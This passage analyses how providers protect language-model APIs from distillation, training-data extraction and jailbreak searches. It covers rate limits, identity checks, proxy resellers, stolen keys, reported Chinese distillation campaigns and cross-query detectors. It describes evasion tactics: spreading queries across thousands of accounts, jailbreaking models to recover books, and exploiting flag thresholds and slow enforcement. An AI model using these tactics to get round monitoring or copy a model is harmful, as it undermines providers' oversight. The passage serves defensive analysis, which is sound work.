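Outsiders also lost a way to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues showed that outsiders can use token scores to detect whether a company has changed a model without telling its customers, or is selling someone else's open-weight model as its own. They thought these benefits outweighed the risks and recommended leaving the APIs as they were. That was a reasonable view in 2024, given how little an attacker gained from the final layer. The case for withdrawing log-probabilities is stronger now, because token-by-token scoring can make distillation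 much more efficient.

Withdrawing outputs worked well against parameter extraction, but it can't stop distillation, since the student learns from the text that customers are paying for.

### Recovering training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, and the right query can make them repeat it. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Their attack made it produce training text 150 times as often as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which includes a shortened version of the work. ChatGPT's safety training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

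Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues went further and tried to recover whole books in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tested four closed models on 13 books, most of them well known. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

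| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Queries to continue the text | Cost of those queries | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported single runs, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. It does show that a query limit offers no protection here, because ordinary customers often send a few hundred queries. Refusals mattered much more. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, while the other three models almost never refused to continue once they had started.

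The number of queries matters less than what the model has memorised. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and for one of the 13 books, no model produced any of the text. As expected, the models also produced none of a novel published after their training. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, in whole or in part, so these results are weak evidence about private text that appears there only once.

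The researchers told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack still worked on some of the systems by then. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more reliably.

### Copying a model within Fernhill's limits

With 20 accounts, an attacker can send Fernhill 10,000 queries a day. Requests for maths solutions or computer code are rarely flagged, so the daily limit restricts copying more than suspensions do, at least until the provider looks for patterns across many queries. The table shows how long the published query counts would take at that rate, assuming one query per training example.

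| What the attacker wants | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a famous novel | About 50 to 750 | Less than a day |
| A narrow skill, such as judging answers | 300 to 2,000 | Less than a day |
| A reasoning set the size of s1's | 1,000 | Less than a day |
| Better reasoning in a small student | 16,500 to 88,900 | 2 to 9 days |
| A set as large as DeepSeek used for R1's smaller models | 800,000 | 80 days |
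| The final matrix of a model like babbage | Up to 40 million | Up to 11 years |

The last attack wouldn't work on Fernhill, because its API returns only text and has no logit bias. Summarised reasoning would make the distilled students weaker than those in the experiments, and an attacker who discards bad answers would need more queries than the table shows.

The daily limit does not protect a narrow skill or a memorised book, but it does slow broad distillation. With 20 accounts, a campaign of 16 million exchanges, the size Anthropic reported, would take more than four years. The limit can also hinder a smaller project if the attacker has only 60 days, since 20 accounts can collect only 600,000 answers in that time. Seven more accounts would raise the total to over 800,000.

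## Setting rate limits and checking who holds an account

In the last example, seven extra accounts made a failed distillation project succeed. How well a real provider's limits protect it therefore depends on how much each account can send and how easily an attacker can open another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules on both, and Anthropic's reports on recent distillation campaigns include enough numbers to test some of these rules.

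### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Anthropic limits each customer's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and caps their monthly spending. Its API documentation page *Rate limits* gives the figures for three standard tiers. OpenAI also has three paid tiers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the limits for that model. The table shows each company's lowest and highest standard tiers in late 2026.

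| Model and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 combined, Start | 1,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 combined, Scale | 10,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
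| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | Set for each customer |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | Set for each customer |

Google shows customers their request limits when they log in, and publishes its spending rules. In July 2026, a new paying customer of its Gemini API could spend $10 in any ten minutes, up to a cap of $250. To reach the next tier, which had a $2,000 cap, a customer had to have paid $100 and waited three days after the first payment. The top tier required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait.

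All three companies apply their limits to an organisation or a project, so 100 programmers at one firm may have to share one allowance, while a person who controls ten organisations could have ten.

Most of the stated reasons for these limits concern capacity and cost. OpenAI says it wants to give everyone fair access, manage the load on its computers and prevent abuse, such as someone flooding the API to disrupt the service. Google gives similar reasons, and says its ten-minute spending limits protect customers from unexpected charges. Anthropic mentions misuse, capacity and accidental overspending. One measure is aimed more directly at attackers: new Anthropic customers may have to start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which the company describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

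A limit meant for sharing capacity has to leave room for busy legitimate customers, so it is usually far too high to hinder an attacker. The spending cap can be much tighter. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so an answer of 2,000 tokens costs ten cents, plus a charge for the prompt. At ten cents per query, a Start-tier customer using the older Opus models could send:

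- 1.44 million queries a day under the request limit
- 288,000 a day under the output-token limit
- 5,000 a month under the spending cap.

Anthropic's lowest monthly spending cap used to be much lower. In October 2025, according to an earlier version of the company's *Rate limits*, a customer who had bought $5 of credit could spend up to $100 a month, and one in the highest standard tier could spend up to $5,000.

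### Checks on who the customer is

Limits per account work better if a provider can stop one person from opening many accounts. OpenAI may require verification before customers use certain models or features, according to its *API Organization Verification*. An individual must show a physical government ID and perhaps take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A business provides its legal name, address and official documents. When OpenAI introduced the process in April 2025, it said the aim was to reduce unsafe use, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so verification protects particular models rather than the whole API.

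Anthropic asks for similar documents in a few situations to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It can also require identification when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Most customers therefore avoid the check, but an attacker can use an account until the signs appear.

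Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever that company operates. It argued that China could compel such companies to share data or help Chinese intelligence services, and that the companies might distil Anthropic's models. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers.

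Trusted-access programmes go further by reserving some abilities for people the provider has reviewed. In OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified security professionals get fewer unnecessary refusals from GPT-5.5, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised penetration tests. OpenAI holds that access should increase with trust and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The company reviews every application and forbids members to resell their access or pass it on to their own customers.

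According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September 2026. This credential is tied to a physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough to use the account.

There is some evidence that restricting access helps prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. However, distillers may have found it easier to get useful answers from publicly available models.

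### What the distillation campaigns looked like

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 relied on proxy services, which buy or create accounts and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It spread this traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that also offer Claude, so no single ban could shut it down.

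By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day. It also attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. These add up to about 190 million, compared with 16 million in the February report.

Anthropic also gave the number of accounts for four of the campaigns. The last column below shows what an average account would spend in 30 days if it kept up the same rate and each exchange cost ten cents.

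| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Spending per account in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million in one day | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About $2,600 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 | About $850 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 | About $40 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | Under 6 | About $17 |

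A few accounts may have been much busier than the average. The Zhipu figure may be too low, because it covers only exchanges that cleaned up reasoning traces for training. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, which would average about 1,100 per account per day if they all went through the 273 accounts. The Moonshot accounts belonged to a proxy network, so they may have carried other customers' queries.

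### Why the limits didn't stop them

An Opus customer in Anthropic's lowest standard tier can send 1,000 requests a minute. Even at the peak, Alibaba's average account sent fewer requests in a day than this limit allows in one minute. If requests were the only limit, one account could have sent all of Moonshot's 300,000 queries in five hours. The limits in force during the campaigns may have been different, but they would have had to be hundreds of times lower to slow the campaigns down.

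Providers can't easily lower their limits that far. If Anthropic had allowed only 100 queries per account per day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could still have collected 350,000 answers a day. At that rate, they could have matched the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for R1's smaller models in less than three days. The limit would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account, but a programmer working with a coding agent might have reached it in a morning.

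Spending caps come closer to working. At ten cents per query, Alibaba's average account would spend $500 in about six days, and would have reached the old $100 cap in little more than one. It would then have to stop until the next month unless it moved to a higher tier. Still, an operator with a supply of new accounts can replace it. The number of new accounts needed each day is

new accounts per day = active accounts ÷ days each account lasts

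An attacker who wants to keep 3,500 accounts active needs about 600 new ones a day if each account lasts six days, and 3,500 a day if each lasts one day. N in the ceiling Q ≤ N × r × T therefore has to count replacements as well as the accounts the attacker starts with.

Banned users seem to have replaced their accounts quickly. Alibaba had one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. After Anthropic banned them, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second pool. In another case, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operators returned within days, and within weeks they were using subscriptions registered under new identities.

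Bans are probably the main reason for using so many accounts, since 30,000 queries a day could be sent from far fewer than 5,380. Sending fewer queries from each account reduces the loss from each ban and makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's.

### Resellers, stolen credentials and bought transcripts

Query budgets are based on the assumption that attackers pay for queries and send them from their own accounts. Proxy resellers, known in China as transfer stations, undermine both assumptions. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found them operating openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram and selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. They keep prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits and by splitting a single subscription among dozens of users.

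Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million at ten cents per query, or $1.5 million at a tenth of that price. Anthropic doesn't report what Alibaba paid, but an assessor who calculates an attacker's budget from the official price could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Resellers also prevent a provider from matching each account to one customer. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When a provider suspends such an account, the reseller bears the loss, and the customer whose queries caused the suspension can continue through another account.

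This matters for jailbreaks too. The estimate for Fernhill assumed that a novice could get 20 accounts and send about 50 queries from each before suspension, or 1,000 in total. If the novice could rent access to a network as large as the one Moonshot used, the same calculation would give 269,000 queries, which would cost about $8,000 at three cents each. That is well within the novice's budget. A reseller would presumably drop a customer who was getting its accounts banned, so the real number should be much lower. Even so, an assessor should check what resellers offer before accepting the figure of 20 accounts.

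An attacker who steals an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the provider, pays nothing for queries because the victim is billed. The attacker also gets the victim's limits and good history, and the victim has already passed any identity check. At ten cents per query, an attacker could run 2 million queries in a month on a key stolen from a customer with a $200,000 monthly cap. Victims don't always notice quickly. In one of the hacking cases Anthropic investigated, the attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks.

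A company can also collect answers without sending any queries. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax set it up to collect training data.

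Other companies had their own customers supply the prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests for their models to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the customers and collected exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then sent their conversations to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and extended a free trial partly to attract more of them. The need to write or collect good prompts normally limits how much data an attacker can gather, but these companies received a constant supply from real users.

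Someone who buys transcripts can't choose the questions, so copying a narrow skill may still require direct queries. For broad distillation, an assessor should record how many answers an attacker could get second-hand, because limits on the attacker's own accounts don't apply to those answers and the provider sees only an ordinary customer asking an ordinary question.

The people whose conversations were collected also suffered a serious loss of privacy. The requests that Moonshot forwarded included internal code and working passwords from large Chinese companies, and requests from DeepSeek's customers exposed login details for a Russian government database.

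### Checking the government advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their own account of the campaigns, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

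The agencies' advisory also describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Because the monthly fee is flat, the cost per query falls as a team sends more. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* reports that StepFun used automated systems to spread its requests across pools of accounts.

Some of the more specific claims don't match the dates on which the models came out.

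| The agencies' claim | Release dates | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, among others, to train V3 and R1 | V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025; the four American models between February and August 2025 | Not for the original V3 and R1 |
| DeepSeek did this between late 2024 and mid-2025, also using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 | No |
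| MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to improve M2 | M2 in October 2025; Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 | Only for a later version of M2 |
| Alibaba used GPT-5 in late 2025 | GPT-5 in August 2025 | Yes |
| StepFun used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 between late 2025 and early 2026 | Opus 4.5 in November 2025; GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | Yes |

DeepSeek released several updates to V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, but the original R1 can't have been trained on output from a Claude model released a month later. Of the models on DeepSeek's list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out distilled data. The dates weaken this argument, since the figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which most of the listed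 models could not have influenced.

The lists show other signs of haste. The one for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence permitting such use. The one for DeepSeek includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never had products with those names, although it did sell GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

The claims about late 2025 and 2026 are better supported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and Anthropic also describes a large campaign by Zhipu (Z.AI) in June and July. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the agencies repeat at least one detail from Anthropic's February report, that a company redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

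### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic and the three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies using it covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of use.

DeepSeek has denied the original charge that it built R1 by copying OpenAI's reasoning. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text. The release dates support DeepSeek as far as Claude is concerned, but DeepSeek's reply doesn't address Anthropic's charges about 2026.

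The accusers have interests of their own. In February, Anthropic argued that its findings strengthened the case for the export controls on advanced chips that it had long supported. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made similar accusations shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing for trade talks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

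It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies describe distillation as central to that progress, while Anthropic wrote in February only that it depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

We can't answer the question by counting exchanges, because many of them were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its 3 million to clean up text it had already collected, Alibaba also had Claude help with its research, and some of Moonshot's exchanges served paying customers. But Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Reinforcement learning still requires a company to do much of the work itself, so "in significant part" seems more accurate than "critical core".

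Even if distillation contributed little to Qwen or Kimi, the account rules failed to block more than 150 million exchanges from one company that wasn't supposed to have an account.

### What stricter identity checks would cost

Identity checks can make new accounts more expensive, which hurts attackers who spread their queries thinly. Suppose a stricter check raises the price of a fraudulent account by $100 and each account lasts ten days. The extra cost per query is

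extra cost per query = extra cost per account ÷ queries per account

This comes to about 1.2 cents for Alibaba's average account, which sent 8,600 queries in ten days, and about 3.5 cents for Zhipu's. For Moonshot's, which sent only 56 queries, it is about $1.80, although other users of the same proxy network would share the cost. An attacker could reduce the extra cost by sending more queries from each account, but those accounts would be easier to notice and would reach the spending cap sooner. Identity checks and limits therefore work better together than alone.

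The benefit disappears if the attacker uses stolen keys or bought transcripts, and stricter checks might make both more popular.

Much of the burden falls on honest customers, who have to hand over a government ID and sometimes a picture of their face. If that picture is stolen, they can't change their face as they would a password. Anthropic leaves the ID and face images with its verification partner, Persona, and looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. It promises not to use them for training. When the checks were announced, TechRadar reported that some users worried about how their data would be stored. A developer made a similar complaint about OpenAI in a forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, warning that the verification company could go bankrupt and sell the biometric data, or lose it to hackers.

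Other customers may lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI rejects scans, digital driving licences and documents from countries it doesn't support, and its staff can't override a failed result. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer describes being locked out of advanced models after passing an ID check, with no explanation or second attempt. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but OpenAI could show it by publishing how many applicants fail and how many of those later prove to be legitimate.

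Regional bans exclude even more people. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers on these projects had bypassed the ban, and colleagues who obeyed it could not use Claude.

Given these drawbacks, strict checks are easiest to justify for the models and abilities that could do the most harm, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Requiring a passport from everyone, even for low-risk uses, would reduce privacy far more, and a distiller could still buy the answers from a verified user.

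## Detecting attacks spread over many queries and accounts

An attacker who gets past the identity checks still has to send queries. Safeguard classifiers evaluate each query separately, while cross-query monitoring searches for patterns across many queries.

### Harm that no single exchange shows

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a China-based studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented people sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of any role-playing or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme. Even a perfect classifier of individual messages would have had little evidence of abuse, but it is much easier to notice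 one customer running thousands of characters.

Distillation requests can look just as ordinary. A jailbreak search usually triggers a series of flags, so providers can monitor those flags for a pattern.

One flagged request can also lead investigators to a pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier had blocked every related exchange too, but the subject and the applicant's institution worried staff enough to look further. They found the covert platform whose operators returned within days of a ban, and learned that it served dozens of researchers.

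### Detectors for image classifiers

Researchers developed cross-query monitoring for image classifiers and other simple models before anyone needed it for chatbots. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and Marchal, 2018) describes a detector for attempts to copy a model. It measures how far each new query from an account is from that account's earlier queries, and raises an alarm if a standard statistical test shows that these distances depart too far from a bell curve.

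The method assumes an ordinary customer's pictures vary naturally. The copying attacks of the time generated many of their queries artificially from a few starting pictures, which distorted the distances. PRADA detected every earlier attack of this kind with no false positives. But an attacker who sends only natural pictures doesn't distort the distances in the same way. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes another defence, reports that PRADA barely reacted even when natural pictures from a different source made up 30% of the queries.

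*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker sends many slightly altered versions of a picture until the classifier mislabels one. The detector stores recent queries and compares each new one with the *k* most similar. If the new query is too close to them, the provider bans the account. The detector can't check anything until it has stored *k* queries, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that it can raise at most one alarm for every *k* + 1 queries. With *k* at 50, an attack of 10,000 queries would produce at most 196 alarms. A smaller *k* gives earlier alarms but makes it easier for a few similar but innocent queries to cause a false one.

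Earlier defences against such attacks examined each query separately. Chen and colleagues argued that storing past queries gave the defender a new advantage, though they still paired their detector with a separate defence against transferred attacks.

*Blacklight* (released in 2020 and formally published in 2022) describes a faster way to make the comparison. The system turns each picture into a fingerprint, a compact code that largely matches the codes of nearly identical pictures. The provider can then look for matching fingerprints instead of measuring the distance to every stored picture. In tests, the system often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack needed several thousand to succeed. Against hypothetical attackers with perfect information about how to improve each query, it detected all attacks of one type and 81% of another.

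Blacklight rejects the suspicious query instead of banning the account. An attacker with many accounts can get around a ban by switching to another one, but with a shared store of fingerprints, Blacklight can still detect the query when it comes from a different account.

All these detectors need a threshold for how similar queries must be to be flagged. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that designers usually choose the threshold by trial and error. They calculated upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of detectors can catch. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found such defences weaker against adaptive attackers.

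Similarity between queries is weaker evidence of an attack for language models. A company that sorts 50,000 customer emails may send the same instructions 50,000 times, and a coding agent may resend most of a conversation at every step. A provider that banned accounts for sending similar queries would lose some of its best customers. Two harmful requests can also mean the same thing but share almost no words. Language-model providers therefore need other evidence, such as flags, payment details and the timing of requests.

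### What flags cost a jailbreak search

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reported that an automated search got past the strongest deployed classifiers but triggered many flags. The search used accounts that were exempt from bans.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a blog post about the work, AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which combines evidence from many exchanges. It argues that improving the classifier alone may not stop an automated search, because the search can keep adjusting to the better classifier. But the search has to fail many times along the way, and a provider can count the failures. AISI expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and considers such bans one example of batch-level monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against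 this attack.

Bans can make an attack much more expensive. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search draws 100,000 flags and the provider bans each account after ten. The search would use up 10,000 accounts, and replacing them at $20 each would cost $200,000, far more than Fernhill's novice could afford. A proxy network with 20,000 accounts could supply them, but one customer's search would get half of its accounts banned.

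The number of accounts depends heavily on how quickly the provider acts and whether it can link accounts to each other:

| How the provider responds | Flags per account lost | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|
| Bans each account at its tenth flag | 10 | 10,000 |
| Has the same rule, but acts so slowly that each account draws 500 flags | 500 | 200 |
| Bans 20 linked accounts together when their combined flags reach ten | 0.5 | 200,000 |

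Slow enforcement can cancel most of the benefit of a strict rule. At Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Opus, an attacker could send 120,000 requests in two hours. If the provider takes that long to respond, a fast search could finish on a single account. To prevent this, software has to suspend or at least slow the account before a person reviews the case.

Linking accounts is harder than counting flags. Anthropic (2026) reports in its transparency data that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. If an attacker lost 10,000 accounts over a month, daily bans would rise by only about 4%. Staff would be unlikely to notice the attacker's search from that number alone. They would have to compare the banned accounts and see that many had sent variations on the same prompt.

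### False flags on honest customers

A strict rule that bans accounts after a fixed number of flags also catches busy customers who have done nothing wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest company that sends 10,000 requests a day will get about ten false flags a day, so a provider with a ten-flag limit will probably ban it within about a day. Someone who sends 20 requests a day will get one false flag every 50 days on average, and could go more than a year without being banned.

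Dividing the flags by the number of queries gives a fairer comparison:

| Account | Queries per day | Flags per day | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small honest customer | 20 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Busy honest customer | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Jailbreak search | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The busy customer and the search have the same number of flags, but the share of queries flagged is 200 times higher for the search. If false flags are random, the busy customer will get more than 20 on only about one day in 600, so the provider could use 20 a day as a warning level for accounts of this size. With 10,000 such customers, about 16 honest ones would still set off a warning every day, so a warning should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

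False flags often cluster in certain accounts rather than occurring at random. A company that makes antivirus software routinely asks about malicious code, so it may repeatedly trip the same classifier. It could have a flag rate of 5% without any bad intent. The provider can compare the account with its own history or with similar businesses, but a new customer has no history. This is one reason to let security firms apply for reviewed access before they start work.

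Fernhill has the same problem on a smaller scale. It allows each account ten flags, which never expire. If 0.1% of harmless queries are flagged, a customer who sends the maximum of 500 queries a day will get a false flag about every two days and reach the limit in about 20 days. If Fernhill lets flags expire at the end of each week, the same customer will average 3.5 false flags a week and reach ten in about one week in 300.

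That change also helps a patient attacker. If 20% of the attacker's queries are flagged, each account can send about 45 queries a week and draw only nine flags. With 20 accounts over 60 days, the attacker could send about 7,700 queries instead of 1,000. Fernhill would do better to also check the share of each account's queries that are flagged, since nine flags in 45 queries are very unlikely to be accidental.

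### Making use of unreliable flags

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags, if genuine attacks are rare. Anthropic's newer monitoring method is a good example. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. It records the following:

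- whether the user may have asked for something harmful, and what kind of harm
- whether Claude refused
- how urgently a person should review the conversation
- a one-sentence explanation.

The assessment takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

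Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the method catches 78% of those. In a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. One such flag would not justify banning a user. The real share of correct flags could be higher or lower, because the 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes.

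Combining flags from the same account makes them much more useful. An honest user with 100 conversations would have one false flag on average. If false flags are random, the chance of that user having ten or more is less than one in ten million. Staff can also start with the conversations that Claude marks as urgent. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

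### Recognising coordinated accounts

Anthropic has built what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems to detect patterns of use typical of distillation. Its February report lists the main signs of a distillation campaign: a huge volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects that are especially valuable for training a model. The company also looks for requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. It doesn't publish the details, presumably because attackers could use them, so outsiders can't tell how often these systems wrongly flag a busy software company as a distiller.

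Other tools look for accounts that act together. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise them as one campaign. In a later case, Anthropic found that the people running a reseller's account logged in through proxy servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. This evidence doesn't depend on what anyone asked Claude, so it can link accounts whose requests have nothing in common.

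Working out which organisation is behind the accounts takes more evidence. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched details in the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had probably collected much of its 13 million exchanges by then.

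A provider can ban a group of accounts without knowing who controls them. Attribution matters more when the provider wants to accuse a company publicly or recognise that company's next campaign. The evidence in Anthropic's February report sounds strong, but Anthropic has described most of it without publishing it, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for the matches.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in February 2026. In a memorandum to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routing services to hide where their requests came from. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. This detection is encouraging because the campaign was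 smaller than any of the three that Anthropic reported that month.

### Anthropic's extraction classifier

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. One is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's protected reasoning.

Two-stage classifiers can be both cheap and accurate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the idea for an earlier system that screens for dangerous content. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The first can afford many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself. For example, if it passes on 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is

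0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Anthropic puts the rate for its extraction classifier below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). It tightens usage limits on accounts that keep attempting extraction and may cut off their access. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

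Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, in categories where the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Before that, blocked requests were free. At three cents per request, 100,000 blocked attempts would now cost an attacker $3,000. If the charges count towards the monthly spending cap, as they presumably do, a customer with a $500 cap could afford fewer than 17,000 blocked attempts a month. An honest company that sends 10,000 requests a day would pay about 30 cents a day for the ten wrongly blocked. The sum is small, but paying for an answer that never arrives is annoying, and losing the answer may matter more than the money.

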